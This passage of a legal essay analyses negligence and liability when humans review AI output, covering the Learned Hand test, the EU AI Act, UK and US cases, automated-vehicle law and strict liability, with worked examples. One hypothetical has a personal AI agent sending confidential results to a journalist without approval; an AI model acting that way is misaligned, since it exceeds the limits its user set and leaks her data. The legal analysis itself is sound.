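| Deployer | Adds an alert for drug conflicts | $20,000 | 20 | $1,000 |
| Developer | Cuts the AI error rate from 2% to 1.5% for all 50 deployers | $200,000 | 500 | $400 |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider here only because it can spread the cost. It would be unreasonable for a single deployer to pay $200,000 to prevent ten injuries. The reviewer's second check still isn't worth its cost.

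Other parties can still be negligent even when one party is the cheapest cost avoider. If the developer improves the system, each reviewer still misses 30 errors, and the alert would catch about 15 of them at $1,333 each. Because that is less than $2,000, a deployer that went without the alert would still be negligent under the Learned Hand test.

The reviewer is sometimes the cheapest cost avoider too, especially when she knows something the developer and deployer don't. A developer can't know that a particular patient mentioned a new medicine this morning, and a deployer can't write an alert for every such detail. In those cases, a ten-second question from the reviewing physician may do more good than any redesign.

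### Three duties for companies

Htin proposes three legal duties to address the weaknesses of human review. Deployers would have to design the review around what people can do. For example, a judge might have to write down her reasoning before seeing an algorithm's risk score, and a hospital would have to train its staff on how the AI fails. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Developers and deployers would both have to keep monitoring the system and report serious failures and near misses to a central database.

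The reporting duty is the easiest to defend because it would supply figures needed for the Hand test. A failure that appeared in the database often enough would also become foreseeable, so a developer would have no excuse for doing nothing about it.

Some of the evidence supports the deployer's duty, since making people reach their own view first reduces over-reliance. Htin also says that a deployer breaches its duty if it uses an opaque system in a high-stakes setting without explanatory aids, such as maps of the data that influenced the output. But in several experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, so a court shouldn't assume that a review with explanations is safer than one without them.

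A bigger worry is that companies could use a checklist to avoid blame. Htin recommends a 36-question framework for designing human review from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. One of its questions is how much agency the human has. A company could answer "very little" and still complete the framework.

Suppose one deployer spends $10,000 completing the checklist and gives its reviewers 20 seconds per output, which lets them catch 30% of errors. Another spends $10,000 planting errors to test its reviewers, finds that they also catch 30%, and doubles their time per output. If completing the checklist were a full defence, the law would protect the first deployer but not the second.

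Htin's proposal is unclear about how strong the defence would be. He suggests that a developer's compliance with a widely recognised standard should be prima facie evidence of reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut. But he also calls this a "safe harbor", which suggests complete protection. He cites a Texas law that protects developers who follow the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so it doesn't determine what an injured person can recover in a negligence suit.

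It would be much better to treat a checklist as rebuttable evidence. Courts can verify a checklist easily, and a small clinic with no experts needs something to follow. But the patient should be able to rebut it with the reviewers' actual workload and catch rate, and the deployer should have to disclose those figures. The checklist would then give little protection to a deployer that had never measured the catch rate.

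### Duties under European law

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act place duties of oversight on companies and none on the individual reviewer. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, which the Act calls providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable those people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

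Having a person present is therefore not enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output. Bauer also warns that regulators can easily see whether a company assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person can catch errors.

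*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although its causes include working conditions that deployers control. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that requiring awareness is enough, and ask whether the law should regulate the bias directly. The NASA experiment supports their doubt, since explaining automation bias to students didn't reduce the number of problems they overlooked.

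These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply in August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education, but according to Bauer, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The Act also doesn't say who must compensate an injured person. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, then dropped it from its work programme in February 2025. The directive would have done little for people injured after a reviewer's approval, because its preamble excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a human then made the decision. The reason given was that causation is no harder to prove in those cases than in cases without AI. That is true, but it overlooks how hard it can be to tell whether the reviewer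 or the design of the review was at fault.

The new Product Liability Directive will help more. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it will apply to products put on the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects, even if the manufacturers were not careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, a court must presume that point once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

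Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person doesn't shrink because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If a defective AI recommends the wrong drug and a careless physician approves it, the patient can recover full damages from the developer, which may then seek a contribution from the physician. The developer therefore has much less to gain from blaming the reviewer than under a rule that divides the damages. But the directive doesn't cover a deployer that simply used a sound product badly, for instance by setting an impossible quota, so the patient would still need to prove that the deployer was negligent.

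### Leaving the checking to the user

Companies sometimes leave the review to the public. In June 2026, a court in Munich held Google liable for false answers in the AI summaries in its search results. As Bruce Schneier (2026) describes in *AI and Liability*, the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

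Google's defence would have made everyone who uses its search engine an unpaid reviewer. Most users have no training, and having to check every summary would defeat the purpose of having them. Someone falsely accused of a crime in a summary also can't make strangers check it. The ruling may be overturned on appeal, and it doesn't cover cases where a company employs a competent reviewer who fails to check the output.

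A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in a 2024 negligence case. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. A correct explanation was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't.

Someone who sets up an AI agent to act for her is both its deployer and its reviewer. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a research leader whose agent answers her email and arranges her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each one, there would be little point in having the agent. Baum and colleagues argue that she should set limits beforehand, such as which messages need her approval, and then inspect the records and adjust the limits. If the agent sends confidential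 results to a journalist, she may not be at fault for missing that message, but she may well be at fault for letting the agent write to journalists without asking her.

### Reviewers who could have looked

Blaming the design can also let careless people off too easily. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to an image from a shop's security camera. The match came with a warning that it was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. A detective then showed a set of photos to a security contractor who had seen only video of the theft, and nobody asked Williams where he had been when it happened.

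The police had months, the authority to stop, and an explicit warning. The checks they didn't make were ordinary police work. Green, who generally objects to blaming the people who operate these tools, grants that the police could have done more. One could also reasonably ask why the department used the software with so few safeguards. In 2024, the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to stop arresting people based only on a face recognition match.

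Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight, from work by Sterz and others. The reviewer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on her judgment, have the power to intervene, and want the oversight to succeed. The deployer and developer largely determine whether she understands the system and can intervene. If they have met those two conditions, she has much less reason to blame them. Most of the lawyers who filed invented citations are in this position, since they could have looked up every case before signing.

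A deployer can often tell whether the fault is in the reviewer or in the design of the review by comparing reviewers. Suppose two hospitals plant the same 200 errors among the outputs their reviewers check. At the first, three reviewers catch about 80% and the fourth catches 45%. At the second, all four catch about 45%. The fourth reviewer at the first hospital is probably doing something wrong, because her colleagues do far better with the same screen and the same amount of time. The reviewers at the second hospital catch about as many errors as she does, but their workload, training or software is the more likely cause.

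A whole team can be careless, so the second hospital should also try changing the conditions. If it doubles the time reviewers have for each output and the catch rate rises to 80%, the old schedule was the problem. If the catch rate doesn't change, the screen or the training may be at fault, or the reviewers may not be trying.

A reviewer who knows that the review is badly designed has a further duty to tell someone. Reporting an impossible quota is an easy precaution against flaws in the review itself. A physician whose signature patients rely on should be expected to object, and eventually to stop signing. It would be harsh to expect the same of a contractor who earns a few dollars for each output and can lose the work overnight. In both cases, a written complaint that the deployer ignored would be strong evidence against the deployer.

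### When both are at fault

The design and the reviewer can both be at fault. In the naproxen case, suppose the company had decided against a cheap alert for drug conflicts and the physician approved the renewal without looking at the medication list. Either the alert or a look at the list would have prevented the injury, so each omission was a cause of it, and neither the company nor the physician can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

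The company might argue that the physician's carelessness broke the chain of causation. American courts usually reject that argument when the later carelessness is what made the earlier conduct risky. An alert is useful because physicians sometimes fail to read the list, so the company can hardly call that failure unforeseeable.

A jury that finds both the reviewer and the designer of the review at fault still has to divide the responsibility, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and the driver who dropped his phone. Any share it assigns to the reviewer reduces someone else's, so Elish's argument has practical importance in court.

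Suppose a patient loses $300,000 and the reviewer is an uninsured contractor with no money. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient collects $210,000 if the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the deployer, but only $120,000 if the deployer's lawyers persuade the jury to assign 60% to the reviewer. The deployer saves $90,000, and the patient goes without it. If the reviewer is an employee, the deployer is vicariously liable for her share and owes the full $300,000 either way, so it gains nothing by blaming her.

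## What standards could replace or supplement the Learned Hand test?

The Learned Hand test needs figures that reviewers rarely have, and it is poorly suited to lapses that no one can wholly avoid. Courts and legislatures could use other standards. Applying each one to the same three people, all of whom were trying to do their jobs, makes the standards easier to compare.

A radiologist reads a mammogram with an AI system's marks on the screen. The AI has marked nothing, she agrees, and the patient turns out to have a cancer that was faintly visible. A content moderator with 36 seconds per post confirms the automatic removal of a small shop's page that broke no rule, and the owner loses a week's sales. A driver using partial automation is sober and facing the road, but after an uneventful hour his mind wanders and his car hits a stopped one. (Assume that the moderator owes the shopkeeper a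 duty of care, although many courts would say she doesn't.)

### Professional custom

Under the Bolam test, English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what a doctor did. In Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a psychiatric patient broke both hip sockets during electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital hadn't given him a muscle relaxant or held him down, and doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was wise. The judge told the jury that this disagreement didn't by itself prove negligence, and the jury cleared the hospital.

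In Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), the House of Lords added that the opinion must "withstand logical analysis", in the words of Legal Futures' *The evolving standard*. A two-year-old boy had suffered brain damage after his breathing failed and no doctor came. The claim depended on whether a competent doctor, had one come, would have put a tube into his airway. Experts disagreed, but the view that a tube was unnecessary had a logical basis, so the claim failed. The judges expected courts to reject experts' opinions only rarely.

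American courts give custom less weight, at least outside medicine. The leading case is The T.J. Hooper (1932), which Learned Hand decided 15 years before Carroll Towing. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so the crews missed the forecasts that had sent other tugs into harbour. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, but a set was cheap and fairly reliable, and Hand held the owners liable. He reasoned that where some firms had thought a device necessary, they were right and the others "too slack", and that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

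In Helling v. Carey (1974), Washington's highest court took the same approach to doctors. Eye specialists didn't routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which affects about one in 25,000 of them. The court found two specialists negligent anyway, because the test was simple and harmless.

Reviewers of AI output follow different practices today, much as some tugs carried radios in 1928 and others did not. Some radiologists read each mammogram before seeing the AI's marks, as those in the MASAI trial did, while others see the marks from the start. On Hand's reasoning, a jury could find the second group negligent if the extra reading is a small enough burden. Under Bolam, neither group is negligent as long as responsible radiologists support each practice.

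A patient could use Bolitho to challenge the second practice, because experienced readers in Taib's study found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they could see the AI's marks. But radiologists in the German programme found more cancers overall with AI, so a court would probably call the practice logical.

But an accepted practice doesn't excuse someone who carries it out badly. In Penney v East Kent Health Authority (1999), screeners had reported three women's cervical smears as clear, and the women developed cancer. Experts disagreed about whether a competent screener could have cleared the slides. The women won because a screener was supposed to clear a slide only if she had no doubt about it. On that approach, our radiologist is negligent if she noticed the shadow and had doubts about it, but dismissed them because the AI hadn't flagged it. If she didn't notice the shadow,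 the result depends on how often competent colleagues would have noticed it.

Custom is a worse guide for the other two people. Content moderation has no established body of professional opinion, and its customs are largely the platforms' own quotas. If every platform allows 36 seconds per post, a rule based on custom would clear the platforms as well as the moderator. Under T.J. Hooper, a court can avoid that result by finding that the whole industry's standards are too lax.

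The driver can't rely on custom, because although many drivers' minds wander, nobody regards that as proper driving. The same distinction between common and proper practice matters for coding agents. Most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through, yet few programmers would defend approving commands unread.

### The UK taskforce's answer

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose chairman is England's most senior civil judge, published its legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. It isn't law, but courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who advised on the new statement. The taskforce concluded that English law can handle AI without a special liability regime.

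For professionals, the taskforce kept the ordinary duty of reasonable skill and care, which it called "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". Clyde & Co explain that courts will need expert evidence and will look at any guidance from regulators. A professional who didn't investigate the tool, didn't understand it well enough or didn't supervise its output is more likely to lose a negligence claim. This standard is sensible, but it leaves the hardest question to expert witnesses, who so far have little settled practice to describe.

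"Understanding" should also be defined modestly. A court could fairly expect a radiologist to learn which kinds of cancer a neural network tends to miss, but not to explain why it scored a particular mammogram as it did, because no radiologist can.

Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the taskforce's three examples: a radiologist who doesn't use an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours, an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could check, and a solicitor who doesn't tell a client that AI could help search a mass of documents.

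The radiologist's two duties concern different decisions, so they do not necessarily put her at risk whatever she does. She should decide whether to use the system by how patients do on average, and MASAI's results favour using it. How carefully she should check a particular mammogram depends on what she can see in it.

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce also thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. That gives companies a reason to add a reviewer even if she catches nothing. If the shop's page had come down automatically,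 the platform would be the obvious defendant, but once a moderator has clicked "confirm", it can point to a human decision. Courts should therefore check whether her 36-second review made any real difference.

Some patients will have no one to sue for negligence. If the AI was wrong but the doctor relied on it reasonably, the claim against her fails. The patient could turn to the developer, but Britain's strict product liability law dates from 1987 and probably doesn't cover software that isn't part of a physical product, such as a chatbot. It might cover a scanner with built-in AI. Unless the patient can rely on a hospital's non-delegable duty, he bears the loss himself. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the 1987 law.

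### Whether the reviewer could do the job

Another approach is to ask whether the reviewer was in a position to catch the error at all. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she has:

- causal power, meaning that she can do something that would avert the harm (a stop button that doesn't work gives her none)
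- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what to do about it
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues make moral responsibility depend only on the first three of these four conditions. A reviewer who could have prevented a harm but didn't bother lacks fitting intentions, which makes her ineffective, but she is still responsible for the harm. A rule that required all four conditions for fault would excuse her. A workable rule would therefore require only the first three for personal fault and treat bad intentions as evidence against the reviewer.

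Unlike custom, this standard helps the driver. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. They say such a person lacks self-control, however willing she is. The moderator can reject the classifier's decision, but she knows only what she can learn in 36 seconds, so she is at fault only if the mistake was obvious in that time. The radiologist had the authority, the image and presumably enough time, so she would find it harder to avoid blame, although she was less likely to notice the cancer because the AI hadn't flagged it.

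The conditions are hard to apply in court because Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough, whereas a judge has to decide one way or the other. Planted errors could help by showing how often competent moderators catch a certain kind of error in 36 seconds. A rate of 10% would be strong evidence that they lacked real access to the facts, and a rate of 90% would be strong evidence that they had it.

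The court would also have to ask why the reviewer lacked self-control. Sterz and colleagues mention lack of sleep and intoxication as causes, but the drunk driver in Philadelphia shouldn't escape liability by being too drunk to pay attention. A reviewer who caused the problem herself needs to answer for that earlier choice, as she would under Cooter and Porat's defence for people who prepare properly.

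When a system works well for months, people check less, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues think this could be either a loss of self-control or a change in intentions. A liability rule based on their account would excuse the reviewer under the first reading and condemn her under the second, for the same behaviour. This is a good reason to heed their warning that their account of responsibility isn't a blueprint for the law. The account's conditions are more useful as a preliminary check. If the deployer didn't give the reviewer the power, information and working conditions she needed, a court should look at the deployer before it considers what she might have done better.

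### Liability only for gross negligence

A legislature could protect reviewers from liability for anything short of gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care. Georgia has done this since 2005 for doctors treating emergencies in hospital. None of our three people would be liable under such a rule. The physician in the naproxen case, who missed a blood thinner that was on her screen, probably would not be liable either.

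Its supporters hope that people who aren't afraid of lawsuits will stop ordering needless scans or following alarms they don't believe. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Daniel Waxman and colleagues, 2014) found that emergency doctors in Georgia, Texas and South Carolina ordered about as many CT and MRI scans after their states adopted rules of this kind as before. Perhaps the doctors didn't trust the protection, or had never ordered the scans mainly for legal reasons.

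The rule's main drawback is that it could leave injured people without compensation. As with an excused lapse, the employer would not be vicariously liable either, so the naproxen patient would get nothing unless he could show that the company itself was careless.

A legislature could avoid this by giving the reviewer a personal immunity and leaving the standard of care alone. Under ordinary American agency law, an employer generally can't rely on an immunity that belongs to its employee, so the patient could still collect from the company. German labour law similarly divides the cost of damage an employee causes at work between her and her employer. She normally bears none of it if she was only slightly careless, part of it if she was ordinarily careless, and all or most of it if she was grossly negligent. Rules like these would spare the reviewer a ruinous bill without making patients pay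 for her mistakes. They would protect patients less when the reviewer is an independent contractor, because there may be no employer to sue.

### Drivers who may stop watching

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives immunity to a "user-in-charge", someone in a car who could take control but isn't controlling it because an officially authorised self-driving feature is on. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that each authorised car must instead have a company responsible for how it drives.

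If the car needs her to take over, it issues a "transition demand", and she has until the end of a "transition period" to take control. Under section 7, *Transition demands* (2024), the government must set requirements designed to make the demand noticeable and the period long enough for her to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely during the period, alert her again when it ends, and deal safely with the situation if she still hasn't responded. Section 7 doesn't give the period's length in seconds, but the government has consulted on setting a minimum, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*.

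Suppose the period is ten seconds. She is immune if the car runs a red light after six seconds, but normally not if it runs one after twelve and she still hasn't taken over. Even then, she keeps her immunity if the car ran the light because it didn't handle her failure to take over as safely as its authorisation required. She is not immune if she deliberately tampered with the car to use the feature where it wasn't authorised. The immunity also doesn't cover offences that don't depend on how the car drives, such as being drunk in charge of it.

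The immunity covers only criminal offences. Under a separate Act of 2018, the insurer of an automated car compensates people injured while the car is driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act passed in May 2024 but is not expected to be fully implemented until the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Nobody can be a user-in-charge until the government starts authorising cars. Its decisions will rely on safety principles that ministers plan to put before Parliament in 2027. Cars will have to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to Lightwood's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

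None of this will help the driver of a partially automated car. Under the Act, a car drives itself only if nobody has to watch the road ready to step in at once, and partial automation requires the driver to do that. Parliament excused people from supervising cars that drive themselves and made a company answer for the driving, but it did not excuse people who must supervise and do it badly.

Other deployers could do the same. A hospital might decide that nobody will read the mammograms its AI scores as least suspicious, and accept responsibility for the results. That may be more honest than having a radiologist sign each one after a few seconds. A similar transition period would also suit escalation reviewers, who would be answerable for a flagged case only once they'd had enough time to understand it.

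### Making companies pay without proof of fault

Under strict liability, the company that deploys or develops an AI pays for the harm the AI causes, even if everybody was careful. In the version most favourable to reviewers, the reviewer would be liable only for deliberate disregard, which means approving an output when she knew of a specific danger or knew that she wasn't checking.

Shavell (2018), in *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, argues that strict liability reduces accidents better than negligence does, for two reasons. First, it encourages every kind of care, including care that courts can't observe. A driver who expects that nobody could prove he was texting has less reason to text if he must pay for any crash he causes. Second, strict liability discourages people from doing too much of a dangerous activity, as liability for lapses does.

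American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. Shavell would drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because a dangerous activity does more damage when it is common. Driving is one of his examples. He would keep the requirement of danger, because strict liability can't prevent much harm when an activity causes little.

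His argument about hidden care fits AI review well, because attention leaves little evidence. But the reviewer would no longer be the one who pays. A hospital can't concentrate for the radiologist, but it can test her with planted errors, change her screen and shorten her shifts. In experiments, the threat of blame has not reliably improved reviewers' attention, so making the hospital pay would probably reduce the radiologist's care only a little and increase the hospital's by more.

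The balance is less clear for the driver. The carmaker would compensate the people in the stopped car, and the driver would pay nothing. He would still have his own safety to think about, but that did not keep the San Antonio driver from going back to his screen after two warnings. A court could fairly call that deliberate disregard, so the San Antonio driver would remain liable under this rule, while the driver whose mind wandered would not.

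Henderson, in *Why Negligence Dominates Tort*, doubts that broad strict liability could work, arguing that courts couldn't settle the disputes it would create and insurers couldn't cover the risks. Both problems can arise when a radiologist and an AI miss the same cancer. The disease was already there, so the court must decide whether the AI "caused" the late diagnosis. If the court asks whether a competent reader would have seen the cancer, it brings back much of negligence law. If it doesn't, the hospital might have to pay even for cancers that nobody could have found.

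For content moderation, the court would first have to decide whether a removal was wrong, which even experts dispute. Platforms also remove a great many posts by mistake. Meta estimated that one in ten of its own removals was a mistake. If the same were true of TikTok's 104 million EU removals in half a year, and each mistake cost someone $10, TikTok would owe about $104 million. It could reduce that bill by leaving more harmful posts up, unless it also had to pay for the damage those posts did.

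Insurance works best when losses are independent of each other. Mistakes by 50 tired reviewers at 50 hospitals will roughly average out, but a faulty update to a system that all 50 hospitals use could injure patients at all of them in the same week. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that strict liability for deployers of AI agents would discourage their use if companies could not manage and insure the risk.

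Shavell is not persuaded by the general objection that strict liability deters useful activities. If an AI service is profitable only because its victims bear their own losses, society may be better off without it. The objection is stronger when strict liability applies to AI but not to the people it replaces. Suppose that, among every 1,000 patients, doctors working alone injure three, one through negligence. Doctors reviewing an AI's output injure two, also one through negligence. Each injury costs $50,000.

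| | Patients injured | Hospital pays under negligence | Hospital pays if strict liability covers only AI | Hospital pays if it covers both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 3 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Doctors with AI | 2 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

If strict liability covers only AI, the hospital saves $50,000 by keeping the more dangerous method. Covering both methods removes this distortion but is a much bigger reform than a law about AI. New Zealand made a change on that scale in 1974, when it replaced most personal injury lawsuits with a public compensation scheme. Injured people there don't need to prove fault, but the organisation that injured them doesn't pay directly for each injury, so it has less of the incentive that Shavell values. By contrast, the EU's new product liability rules cover only defective products.

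### Making professionals bear the risk

Some American politicians want to move the cost in the opposite direction. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil claims over their AI's errors when a doctor, lawyer or other learned professional uses the system to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it is known to fail, and keep that information up to date. The bill would still allow claims for reckless or deliberate misconduct. It went to a Senate committee and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

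The moderator and the driver aren't learned professionals, so the bill wouldn't affect them. The radiologist would keep her existing duty of care but could no longer share the blame with the developer. In the naproxen case, a jury assigned $60,000 of the patient's loss to the developer. With the immunity, the patient or the other defendants would bear that amount.

Lummis's approach has some merit because a professional chooses her tools and knows her patient, and information about an AI's failures would help her catch them. A radiologist who learned that a system did poorly on women who had had breast surgery could examine their mammograms more closely. But she can't tell from a list of known failures which of today's "normal" results is wrong. The bill would also weaken developers' incentive to fix errors that they can often prevent more cheaply than professionals can.
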